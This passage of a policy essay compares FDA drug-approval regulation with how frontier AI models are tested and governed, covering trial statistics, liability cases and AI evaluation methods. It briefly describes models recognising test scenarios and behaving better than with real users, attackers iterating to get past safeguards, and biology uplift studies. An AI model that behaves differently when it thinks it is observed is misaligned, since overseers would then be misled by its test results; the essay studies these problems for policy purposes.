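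German doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects in November 1961, and Merrell withdrew its FDA application in March 1962. By then it had given the drug to doctors "for investigational use". Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster* reported that 1,231 doctors had received it, up from an earlier estimate of about 100. They had given the tablets to nearly 20,000 patients, several hundred of them pregnant, and doctors later documented 17 American children with deformities from the drug. The FDA had prevented the sale of thalidomide, but it had little control over what a firm could call a trial.

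The near disaster helped to pass a drug bill already before Congress, which became the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Firms now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The burden of proof moved from the FDA to the firm, so a firm could no longer sell a new drug just because the agency had not objected. The FDA also gained more control over human testing. *Reform, Regulation, and Pharmaceuticals* (Greene and Podolsky, 2012) traces the modern system of phased trials to this law.

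Hooper and Henderson (2024) argue in *Two Thalidomide Disasters* that the amendments would have done little or nothing to prevent the thalidomide tragedy. They are right about the requirement to prove that a drug works, because thalidomide did work as a sedative and Kelsey had kept it off the market under a law that covered only safety. But the American children were harmed through uncontrolled trials, which the amendments did address, and Kelsey had held out under rules that favoured the applicant.

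### What firms claimed before they had to prove it

The new standard also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. From 1966 the National Academy of Sciences reviewed more than 3,400 of them at the agency's request, and the FDA made the final decisions. The firms had claimed over 16,000 uses for these products. This review, the Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI), is an unusually large record of the claims an industry makes about its products when it does not have to prove them.

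The reviewers found adequate evidence for only about a fifth of the claimed uses. By 1984 the FDA had judged about 2,225 of the products effective for at least one use, according to the agency's answer to Congress in Karst's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* (2016). Waxman counts 1,099 of 3,443 products, almost a third, as having no proven use. Another tally lists 1,051 such products, with 167 cases undecided at the time. Some of the products that failed had been among the 200 best-selling drugs.

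Roughly two-thirds of the products thus did something useful. Firms more often oversold a drug that worked for one condition, by promoting it for several others, than sold a drug that did nothing. The drugs that lacked proof were not necessarily useless either, because the reviewers applied a standard that firms had not had to meet when they did their studies. Some makers may also have dropped an old, cheap product rather than pay for new trials.

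A firm that paid for a proper trial to win over doctors gained little over a rival that cited a private letter, because busy doctors rarely checked references. At hearings in the 1950s and 1960s, witnesses told Congress that doctors could not tell good evidence from bad. One expert looked up the seven references in a typical drug advertisement. Two were studies still "in press", three were private communications with the company, and the other two did not support the claims.

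The hormone DES shows the harm this could do. Firms sold it from the 1940s to prevent miscarriage, and between five and ten million American women took it. In 1953 an independent trial found that it did not prevent miscarriage, but firms kept promoting it. The FDA did not warn against its use in pregnancy until 1971, after doctors began finding a rare cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. Waxman points out that a rule requiring proof that drugs work would have kept DES from these women before anyone knew it was dangerous.

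The DESI review also shows how hard it is to remove a product that is already on sale. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision as recent as May 2026, on a group of hormone combinations, and five proceedings still open, including one on amphetamines. The drugs in an open proceeding may stay on the market. Before approval, each month of delay costs the firm money, so it has reason to supply what the regulator asks for, but after approval the firm keeps earning money for as long as a decision to remove the drug is delayed.

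### How the power to refuse affects a firm's choices

An approval requirement affects many drugs that the regulator never rules on. Daniel Carpenter and Michael Ting collected data on 16,723 drugs that had reached human testing, and firms had submitted only 2,789 of them, or 16.7%, to the FDA. Firms had abandoned the others or left their development unresolved. Many of those drugs did not work, so the figure doesn't measure how many drugs firms held back because they feared refusal.

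*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models how that fear operates as a game between a firm and a regulator. The firm knows slightly more than the regulator about how good its product is. It can pay for up to two pass-or-fail tests, whose results are public. At each point it can apply for approval, test again or give up. Both sides want good products on the market, but the regulator sets a higher bar.

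A product that the firm privately rates highly meets the regulator's standard after one successful test, while a lower-rated product needs two. The regulator sees the test result but not the firm's private opinion, so a firm with a weaker product may be tempted to apply after a single success. In many cases the regulator's best response is to reject some of the applications made after one success, just often enough to make bluffing unprofitable. Firms with the best products and early successes then tend to apply first, while the others test again or withdraw. The regulator deters firms from submitting the worst products, but it cannot screen out those just below its standard.

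Carpenter and Ting compared the model with FDA decisions, counting a later label change or a withdrawal abroad as a sign of a bad approval. The results mostly fit their predictions about large and small firms, although one supporting estimate used only 18 drugs. Carpenter and Ting did not directly test whether firms hold back weak products. Half of the 196 drugs in one of their samples later needed serious label changes, which shows that approval leaves much unknown about a drug.

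A simplified example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a drug will earn its maker $2 billion if the FDA approves it, and that the trials cost $500 million. The trials and the review are good but imperfect, so a good drug has a 90% chance of approval and a bad one has a 10% chance. Let *p* be the firm's own estimate of the chance that its drug is good. The chance of approval is then:

0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*

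The firm's expected profit in billions of dollars is:

2(0.1 + 0.8*p*) − 0.5 = 1.6*p* − 0.3

This is positive only if *p* is above 0.1875, so the firm goes ahead if it thinks the drug has better than about a 19% chance of being good. Other costs change the answer:

| Situation | The firm goes ahead if it thinks the chance of a good drug is |
|---|---|
| Approval required, trials cost $1 billion | above 50% |
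| Approval required, trials cost $500 million | above about 19% |
| Approval required, trials cost $100 million | anything, even zero |
| No approval required, launch costs $50 million | anything, even zero |

When trials are cheap, a firm gains by testing even a drug that has no hope of working, because a 10% chance of a mistaken approval is worth $200 million. Without an approval requirement, the firm makes $1.95 billion whatever it believes about the drug.

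The last row leaves out lawsuits and reputation, on which the argument for self-governance depends. To make the firm as careful as it is with $500 million trials, the loss it expects from these if it sells a bad drug would have to be $2.4 billion, which is more than the drug would earn. To match the 50% threshold, the expected loss would have to be $3.9 billion. Both figures already allow for the chance that nobody traces the harm to the drug. If people trace only one harm in four, the firm would have to lose four times as much in each traced case, or $9.6 billion instead of $2.4 billion.

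Drug firms are therefore cautious partly because they expect the FDA to refuse weak drugs. If a firm drops a drug with a 15% chance of being good for this reason, it appears to have restrained itself, and no refusal appears in the FDA's records. Anyone who compared the drugs that firms dropped with those the FDA refused would credit the firms with caution that the FDA caused.

By the same calculation, the requirement also keeps some drugs that work from reaching patients. If trials cost $1 billion, the firm gives up a drug that it thinks has a 40% chance of being good. Across a hundred such drugs, patients would lose about forty that work. The firm would also give up a drug worth only $500 million, perhaps because few people have the disease, even if it were certain that the drug worked.

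### The case that the FDA is too strict

Sam Peltzman, a University of Chicago economist, tried to measure this loss in 1973. According to a summary of his evidence by Cafe Hayek (2020), a free-market economics blog, the number of new drugs fell by 60% in the decade after the 1962 amendments. Peltzman concluded that patients had lost far more from the missing effective drugs than they had saved by not buying ineffective ones.

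His critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that it also fell in countries without such a law. Economists who later compared the United States with Britain found that drug research became less productive in both, but more so in the United States, so the law probably caused only part of the decline. Counting new drugs also gives a breakthrough the same weight as a slight variation on an old molecule, and witnesses at the congressional hearings had complained that firms were producing many such variations. The DESI results also make it harder to believe that little money was being wasted on ineffective drugs.

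Other critics have tried to count deaths. The clinical pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that the late arrival of the heart drug alprenolol, a beta-blocker, caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting call such claims plausible but note that they lacked a rigorous statistical method and that, to their knowledge, nobody had confirmed or refuted them. A later estimate was lower and put less of the blame on the FDA, but it was no better supported. Delay almost certainly caused deaths, but the number is unknown.

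In 1992 Congress acted to shorten FDA reviews while keeping the approval requirement. Drug firms agreed to pay a fee with each application, and the FDA agreed to hire 600 more examiners. By 1997 it was to review 90% of ordinary new drugs within 12 months and 90% of urgent ones within six. Firms had good reason to accept, since the agency estimated that an extra month on the market was worth an average of $10 million to them. Review times fell, but the time firms spent on clinical trials did not.

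Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, argues that the FDA's requirement to prove that a drug works is too strict. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one use, doctors may legally prescribe it for others, and they do so widely, especially for cancer patients and children. Doctors seem to manage these "off-label" uses without proof to the FDA that the drug works for them. Tabarrok also argues that the United States should accept approvals by comparable foreign regulators. That proposal would still leave a regulator in charge, so it gives little support to self-governance.

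Off-label prescribing gives him an example of doctors and researchers judging whether a treatment works. But the firm has already had to establish the drug's dose and common side effects for its first use. The years before 1962, when firms didn't have to prove that a drug worked for any use, look worse. The antibiotic chloramphenicol could cause a serious and sometimes fatal blood disease, and its label carried a warning. According to documents that Waxman cites, the company's salesmen kept recommending it for a wide range of uses, and doctors prescribed it for minor infections.

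Some critics think the FDA is too lenient. Light and Lexchin argue in *The FDA's new clothes* that it approves harmful and ineffective drugs, and they begin with Vioxx. The FDA can be both too lenient and too slow, since an agency can delay a valuable drug and still miss a danger in another.

### Why the regulator leans towards refusal

Officials can err by approving a bad drug or by refusing a good one, but the public usually notices only the bad approvals. People injured by an approved drug can be identified and have doctors and lawyers, and a congressional committee can ask who signed the approval. Someone who dies for lack of a drug that never reached the market may not know it existed. President Kennedy gave Frances Kelsey a medal for holding back thalidomide, but officials seldom receive one for approving a good drug a year early.

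Suppose an official thinks a drug has a probability *q* of being good, and expects *w* times as much blame for approving a bad drug as for refusing a good one. Her expected blame is *w*(1 − *q*) if she approves the drug and *q* if she refuses it, so she minimizes her expected blame by approving only if *q* is greater than *w*/(1 + *w*). She needs to be more than 50% sure the drug is good if the blame is equal, 80% if approving a bad drug brings four times the blame, and 90% if it brings nine times. She can be honest and competent and still refuse many drugs that would do more good than harm.

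Patients can shift the balance between caution and speed by organising. In the 1990s, people with HIV and other fatal illnesses campaigned for faster decisions, and new rules let the FDA accept early signs of benefit, such as a laboratory measurement, in place of proof that patients lived longer. The campaigns also made delays visible, so the agency could expect to be blamed for them.

It is also reasonable for the FDA to lean somewhat towards refusal. A firm can return with better evidence after a refusal, but a doubtful drug can stay on sale for a long time once it reaches the market, as the DESI review shows. This argument is weakest for patients with a fatal disease and no other treatment, who can't wait for the firm to return. The FDA applies a looser standard to them under expanded access, so firms can look stricter than the agency in these cases, even though the agency usually sets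 the higher bar for sale.

### Evidence that firms would not otherwise produce

The refusals may matter less than the evidence that firms gather to avoid them. Carpenter (2024) points out in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that most of the cost of approval regulation lies in the experiments before the decision, and that the agency's power to set rules for those experiments depends heavily on its power to refuse. If the agency could not refuse, a firm could ignore its request for a larger trial, as Merrell might have ignored Kelsey if she had only been able to give advice. Carpenter leaves open whether the extra testing that firms do to satisfy the agency is worth its cost, which depends partly on how much the results help people outside the firm.

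Requiring approval before sale often helps a great deal. A doctor who treats fifty patients cannot tell whether a drug has raised the risk of a heart attack from 1% to 2%, and no single patient has reason to pay for a trial that could. Once someone has run the trial, every doctor can use the result. A firm has reason to pay for the trial if it cannot sell the drug without one, but it will hesitate if rivals can. The AI Now Institute describes the drug industry before the FDA as largely opaque, and credits the agency with building a field of expertise by making firms document their products. The FDA also publishes much of what firms submit, along with its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the firms' analysis.

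Evidence of this kind may also make people more willing to use new products. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, model how an approval requirement affects consumers' confidence in a product when it first appears. If people trust new drugs more because a regulator has checked them, patients may start using good drugs sooner, and a count of drugs lost to regulation would miss this benefit.

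An approval requirement can do all this only if the tests separate good products from bad ones. In the example above, a good drug had a 90% chance of approval and a bad one 10%. Suppose the tests were much poorer, and the chances were 60% and 40%. With trials costing $500 million, the firm's expected profit would be 0.3 + 0.4*p* billion dollars, which is positive whatever the firm believes about its drug. The firm would therefore apply with any drug, and the regulator would approve two of every five bad drugs.

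## What a drug trial can show and what an AI test can show

Self-governance and approval requirements depend equally on good tests, because a firm can be careful only about harms it can measure. Drug firms have the randomised trial, which doctors and regulators have refined since the 1940s. AI developers have several newer methods, most of them quicker and cheaper than a trial, but so far these have been less conclusive.

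### What a randomised trial supports

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to the new drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo or an older treatment. This tends to spread age, illness and habits evenly between the groups, so a large difference in results probably comes from the drug. Where possible, the researchers also blind the trial, so that neither patients nor doctors know who is taking what. They choose the main outcome, or end point, in advance, because otherwise they could measure twenty things and report whichever looked best.

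The result shows only how one dose compares with one alternative when given for one condition to patients like those in the trial. If a firm doubles the dose or gives the drug to children, it needs new evidence.

General-purpose AI models have no obvious counterpart to the dose, the condition or the patient in a drug trial. The AI Now Institute points out that developers rarely make claims specific enough to test against an agreed end point. Carpenter and Ezell add that the product itself is hard to define, because a developer can sell the same model with different instructions, filters and tools, and each combination may behave differently. They also note that nobody can estimate how likely some harms from AI are.

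mxschons suggests narrowing the product, for example by training a model only on code or only on biology, so that one set of tests could cover its uses. That would make testing easier, but customers pay for general models largely because they can do many things.

### The rule of three

A trial in which nobody suffers a particular harm does not show that the harm never happens. Suppose the drug causes it in each patient with probability *p*. The chance that all *n* patients escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

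(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a million people later take the drug, it could cause liver failure in nearly a thousand of them without contradicting the trial. mxschons gives 3,000 as the minimum number of participants in vaccine development, and says that serious harms at rates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are often unacceptable.

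The rule suits harms that almost never occur without the drug. Heart attacks are common even without it, so researchers have to compare two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, they need about 2,300 patients in each group. Researchers will find some rarer harms only after the drug is on sale.

### Counting clean runs of an AI model

Engineers use the same reasoning to certify machines, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) calls it well established. To be 95% confident that an AI model fails less than once in a million tries, a developer needs about three million tries without a failure.

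A failure rate of one in a million can still matter when a model is widely used. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) With one failure per million requests, a model that answered a billion requests a day would fail about 1,000 times a day. In the study, researchers collected 9,000 answers from each model to 90 prompts. Even if they had found no failures, the rule of three would only have excluded a failure rate above 1 in 3,000. Models with similar scores on ordinary safety tests could differ tenfold or more in the number of failures at scale.

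The same prompt can produce a safe answer once and a harmful one later, because a model usually chooses its words partly at random. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures in every model tested when researchers repeated fixed prompts. The estimated failure rate was close to zero after a few repeats and settled at a higher level only after more.

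Three million tests without a failure are good evidence only if the tests are independent and resemble the model's later use. Random tests don't resemble hostile use, because hostile users search for requests that get past the model's safeguards. Suppose one in a million random requests does so. A person who varies the wording and learns from each refusal may find such a request in an afternoon, then use it repeatedly and post it online. The random test would have measured only the risk from ordinary users.

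The developer can also weaken the evidence unintentionally. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* considers the possibility that a system's makers have already adjusted it to pass the test. If a developer trains its AI model on the test prompts or similar ones, a perfect score is weak evidence of how the model will respond to other prompts.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the chance of a kind of failure that nobody has yet seen. It adapts a classic method for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist meets will belong to a new species. If 10,000 test sessions include 20 kinds of failure that occurred only once each, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. The paper's version stays valid when a developer checks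 the estimate after every session and stops testing as soon as it is low enough. With an ordinary estimate, repeated checking makes it too easy to stop when the estimate is low only by chance.

Li and colleagues assume that the pattern of use stays fixed after release. The tests may cover a different mix of tasks if the developer knows how that mix differs from actual use. Assuming fixed use is reasonable for people who ask a coding assistant to fix bugs, but much less so for attackers, who change their approach once they learn what the developer has blocked.

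An AI system's chance of completing a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure, also depends on whether it keeps its progress after a failure. Developers sometimes test whether a system could complete such a task by starting it at each step in turn. Suppose there are four steps and the system succeeds at each one 1% of the time. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, 100 attempts at single steps give it roughly a one-in-a-million chance of finishing. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about 1.8%.

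Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate what a tester can conclude when an AI system fails all ten tries at each step of a four-step task. If each failure wipes out all progress, the tester can be 97.5% confident that the system's chance of completing the task in 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the system keeps its progress after a failure, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the system does no better in real use than in the test, which the test cannot confirm.

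### How developers and institutes test models

Capability tests put questions or tasks to a model and compare its score with that of experts. A low score used to be reassuring, because a model that knew less than a virologist probably couldn't guide a beginner through a virologist's work. But in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026). A score that high can't rule out that the model is dangerous, but it doesn't prove that it is, because answering a question is easier than carrying out an experiment.

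Developers also ask specialists to try to get harmful help from a model. They look for uplift, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes as a change in what people can do because they have AI. The results vary with the model and the test. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, includes a table of such studies. The table lists a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts that found no significant uplift, and a later trial that found Claude Opus 4 raised performance by a factor of 2.53 and Claude Sonnet 4 by a factor of 1.70.

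If one team fails to get dangerous help from a model, the next team might still succeed. mxschons therefore proposes sampling attackers the way a drug trial samples patients. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 groups with a budget of $1 million could succeed, a developer would need about 3,000 such groups to try, and all of them to fail. That would cost about $3 billion, roughly a hundred times as much as a large drug trial. The result would hold only if the hired groups were as determined as real attackers, and it would not cover techniques invented after the test.

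Other tests look at behaviour, such as whether a model deceives its user. In a Petri audit, another AI model plays the user and simulates the surroundings, including the results of any tools the tested model uses. Models can often detect that such a scene is artificial. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites earlier work in which models rated audit records as less realistic than matching records of real use 95% of the time. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with a customer. Drug researchers face a milder version of this problem. Patients who know they are in a trial may report their symptoms differently, but this knowledge doesn't change how their livers process the drug.

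*Improving Evaluation Realism* tests two ways to make evaluations more realistic. In one, a copy of the tested model chooses the most realistic of several possible next moves for the auditor. In the other, the tested model runs inside real software such as the coding tool Claude Code. The changes narrowed the gap in realism substantially. They also confirm that the set-up affects the result, so a developer could get a better or worse picture of the same model by changing the software around it.

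Outside institutes add expertise and some independence. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far advanced models could help people cause chemical or biological harm, and shares its findings with developers, British officials and allied governments. It can inform a decision to release a model but cannot make that decision. Some makers of specialised biology tools withhold details to prevent misuse, but a general coding agent might be able to rebuild the tools from what is public. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a new test for this danger. A review of one product could miss it, because the risk of publishing a partial description of a tool depends on what other firms' models can do.

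According to METR's post, the gap between the end of training and planned release is days or a few weeks. That is enough time for benchmarks and a few rounds of expert testing, but not for a two-month trial with human volunteers.

### A randomised trial of AI help for novices

The closest thing to a clinical trial of an AI danger was run in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions, working without instructors on tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus common in gene therapy.

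The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One had the internet with AI tools blocked. The other had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safety filters switched off. The main end point, registered in advance, was success in growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, but the participants knew whether they had AI.

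| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. The group with AI did slightly worse on the main end point.

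The trial was too small to settle the question, because only nine people completed the core tasks. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculated that, at the rate they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

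Other results suggest that AI gave some help. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main end point, but it makes a very large effect unlikely for those models and users.

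The reason for the weak effect matters because bad AI advice is easier to fix than a novice's lack of manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) examined the AI group's chat records and notebooks for the DNA task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Under the original coding, 56 participants had asked for the right materials, but many of them had asked for several DNA fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right fragments and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice at a step that required no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so they might give novices more uplift, though it would take a new trial to confirm this.

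On computer-based tasks, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts. The table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists a 2026 computer-based study of 57 novices in which AI made answers 4.16 times as accurate. A developer that tested only on a computer would have concluded that AI greatly helped novices, but the main laboratory result showed no benefit.

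Neither end point is the harm that people fear. The laboratory tasks left out buying materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one project. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Drug regulators face a similar gap when they accept a laboratory measurement in place of evidence that patients live longer, but they can check survival later. Checking the forecasters' estimate that way would mean waiting for outbreaks.

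One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, put its cost at $1.9 million and said it took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it ran. He proposed running such trials perhaps twice a year, with quicker tests for each model in between. This would be reasonable only if a developer could tighten the safeguards on a released model when a trial went badly, so it would not work for a model whose files anyone can download and keep. The trials would also leave out other dangers, such as AI helping a team of experts to design a new weapon, which he expects to be much harder to study.

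Some researchers think the drug trial is the wrong template. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a small earlier pilot, argues that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies. It proposes instead describing in detail how AI changes what people do, because regulators do not currently face a yes-or-no decision. Small studies can reveal mistakes that a success rate hides, as the chat records did. But a firm deciding whether to release a model does face a yes-or-no decision, and the state would too under approval regulation.

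### Side effects and misuse

Most drug trials test whether a drug helps or harms the person who takes it. Researchers seldom study whether someone might use it against other people, and mxschons points out that the phases of drug testing were never meant for this. According to mxschons, AI experts define a catastrophe as starting at thousands of deaths, which is roughly the worst outcome that drug developers plan for.

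Drug firms do have to study one form of misuse. When a new drug acts on the brain in a way that people might enjoy, the FDA expects the firm to test its potential for abuse. The usual human study recruits recreational drug users who are not dependent. They take the new drug, a placebo and a drug that people are known to abuse, in random order and without knowing which is which, and rate how much they like each one. For painkillers designed to resist abuse, laboratory staff also try to get around the tablet's protections by crushing it, dissolving it or other means, much as specialists try to get around an AI model's safeguards.

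These tests can show that a drug is attractive, but they can't show that nobody will misuse it. American law therefore also controls access. The Drug Enforcement Administration places drugs with a potential for abuse in one of five schedules, with stricter rules for the more dangerous ones. Oxycodone, the opioid in OxyContin, is in Schedule II, so pharmacists may not refill a prescription and the agency limits how much firms can make. It was already in that schedule when Purdue began selling OxyContin, and the controls did not prevent the disaster.

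In 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a tablet that was harder to crush. Evans, Lieber and Power found in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2019) that the change pushed many users to heroin and did not reduce total deaths from opioids and heroin. The new tablet worked as intended, but testing the tablet alone could not have predicted this outcome. Similarly, a developer that strengthens its model's safeguards may send some attackers to a rival's model.

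The nearest AI counterpart to drug scheduling is to give the most dangerous capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Access to drugs is easier to control because pharmacies dispense physical pills, and only one person can take each pill. Someone who finds a way around an AI model's safeguards can share it with thousands of others for free.

### What is easier to test in AI

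Defenders of self-governance can fairly reply that AI developers have advantages that drug firms lack. Testing a model on a dangerous request harms no patient if the model is cut off from real systems. The developer can try extreme cases that no ethics committee would allow in people, run the same test thousands of times on identical copies, and change one feature at a time to see which ones matter. If the model fails, the developer can often retrain it within weeks, whereas a chemist cannot remove a toxic effect from a molecule without making a different drug.

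Developers also have records of how people use earlier models. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026 to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. For GPT-5.4, they made the forecasts without seeing the outcomes. They also studied whether a model is less likely to notice it is being tested in simulated use than in handwritten scenarios. Drug firms cannot test a new drug on the records of past patients in this way. The method suits common failures best. Even if all 1.3 million conversations had involved one model and none had contained a certain failure, the rule of three would rule out only rates above about 1 in 430,000, and only for the kinds of request that users had already made.

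Cheap testing also lets an AI developer adjust a model and test it again until it passes, a problem that defenders of self-governance tend to overlook. Drug trials are expensive, which discourages firms from submitting products they doubt. Suppose a bad model has a 10% chance of passing a test, and the developer tries ten versions that are no safer than the original. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An outsider who saw only the final result would take it as strong evidence of safety. Drug firms must publicly register most of their trials before they have the results, so others can see how many they ran, but AI developers have no such duty for their tests.

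## Who pays when a product does harm

Some products hurt people even though they passed every test. The injured can then sue the maker under product liability, the law that decides when a firm must pay for harm its product causes. In the United States this is mostly state law. A claim may rest on negligence, meaning the firm took less care than it should have, or on strict liability, which makes a firm pay for harm from a defective product however careful it was. In drug cases the alleged defect is often the label, and the patient argues that the firm knew or should have known of a danger and did not properly warn doctors.

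The argument for self-governance rests partly on lawsuits over harmful products. These have sometimes made drug firms stricter than the FDA, though patients have not always benefited.

### Lawsuits against a drug that the FDA thought safe

In 1983 Merrell Dow stopped selling Bendectin, which left American women without an FDA-approved drug for nausea in pregnancy. Hundreds of parents sued the company, claiming that Bendectin had caused birth defects. The evidence did not support them, and the jury in the largest trial later found for the company. But by then Merrell Dow had decided that a cheap old product did not justify the cost of defending and insuring it.

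The FDA's *Determination That Bendectin Was Not Withdrawn From Sale for Reasons of Safety* (1999) confirmed that the agency did not consider the drug unsafe or ineffective. According to *Maternal safety of the delayed-release doxylamine and pyridoxine combination for nausea*, hospital admissions for the most severe form of pregnancy sickness doubled after the withdrawal. *The Leading Concerns of American Women with Nausea and Vomiting of Pregnancy* reports a threefold rise between 1983 and 1988, and says there was no such trend in Canada, where doctors kept prescribing the combination. The figures differ, and other things may have changed in those years, but the Canadian comparison makes the drug's absence the most likely cause. The FDA approved an identical combination in April 2013, after a new randomised trial.

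A firm that stops selling a drug loses only its own profit, while patients bear the rest of the loss. If juries might blame a safe product for harm, the firm can easily be too careful. From the outside, this excess caution looks the same as the caution people cite as a reason to trust drug firms with safety.

Congress had to deal with this problem for vaccines. In the early 1980s parents sued the makers of the whooping cough vaccine, claiming that it had damaged their children's brains. Several makers left the market, prices rose steeply and doctors feared shortages. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 set up a compensation fund, now financed by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease prevented. Families must apply to the fund before they can sue. They do not have to prove that anyone was at fault, and injuries on an official list are presumed to have been caused by the vaccine.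 The fund has paid more than $5 billion since 1988.

In exchange, vaccine makers gained protection from most lawsuits, including, after a 2011 Supreme Court ruling, any claim that they should have designed a vaccine more safely. Congress could remove the threat of these lawsuits without leaving vaccines unchecked because they still need FDA approval. AI developers have no such regulator, so similar protection from lawsuits would leave much weaker safeguards.

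### Warnings that the FDA had not required

Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic in Vermont in April 2000 with a migraine. A physician assistant injected Phenergan, a nausea drug made by Wyeth, directly into her vein. Some of the drug reached an artery, gangrene set in, and doctors amputated her forearm. The label warned about the danger of the drug entering an artery, but it did not specifically warn against injecting it directly into a vein. Giving it through a drip would have removed nearly all the risk. A jury awarded her $7.4 million.

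In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the drug firm Wyeth was sued over an amputation that followed an injection of its drug. Wyeth argued that it could not be liable because the FDA had approved the label, but six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed. FDA rules let a firm strengthen a warning before seeking approval, so Wyeth could have acted alone. It had reason to act, since the trial record contained at least 20 reports of similar amputations since the 1960s. The trial judge found that neither Wyeth nor the FDA had given the method of injection more than passing attention. The majority noted that the FDA has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that manufacturers know more about their own products. It also said that lawsuits uncover unknown dangers and give firms a reason to disclose them promptly.

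The ruling treats FDA approval as a minimum. A drug firm that learns of a danger after approval must warn doctors whether or not the agency has asked it to, and anyone it fails to warn can sue. This is probably the best mechanism in drug law for getting firms to do more than their regulator requires. But Justice Breyer, who agreed with the result, noted an argument that lawsuits can raise prices until some sick people can't get the drugs they need. The FDA also worries that too many warnings about remote risks can hide the serious ones.

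The FDA seems at first to have stopped Merck from being careful with its osteoporosis drug Fosamax. The drug slows the breakdown of old bone, which prevents many fractures but may also keep small cracks from healing, so that in rare cases the thigh bone snaps. Merck proposed a stronger warning in 2008, the FDA rejected it in 2009, and patients then sued Merck for not including that warning. WLF (2025), a legal group that often sides with business, calls this the clearest possible case of a firm that could not obey both state and federal law.

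The U.S. Supreme Court's account in *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019) is less flattering to Merck. Merck had asked to warn of "stress fractures", a term that most doctors associate with minor injuries. The FDA objected to that wording, accepted a mention of thigh fractures elsewhere on the label, and invited Merck to revise and resubmit its application. Merck withdrew it instead. The FDA later ordered a warning about the more serious fractures. Merck at first resisted and again proposed the milder term, but the warning was added to the label in 2011.

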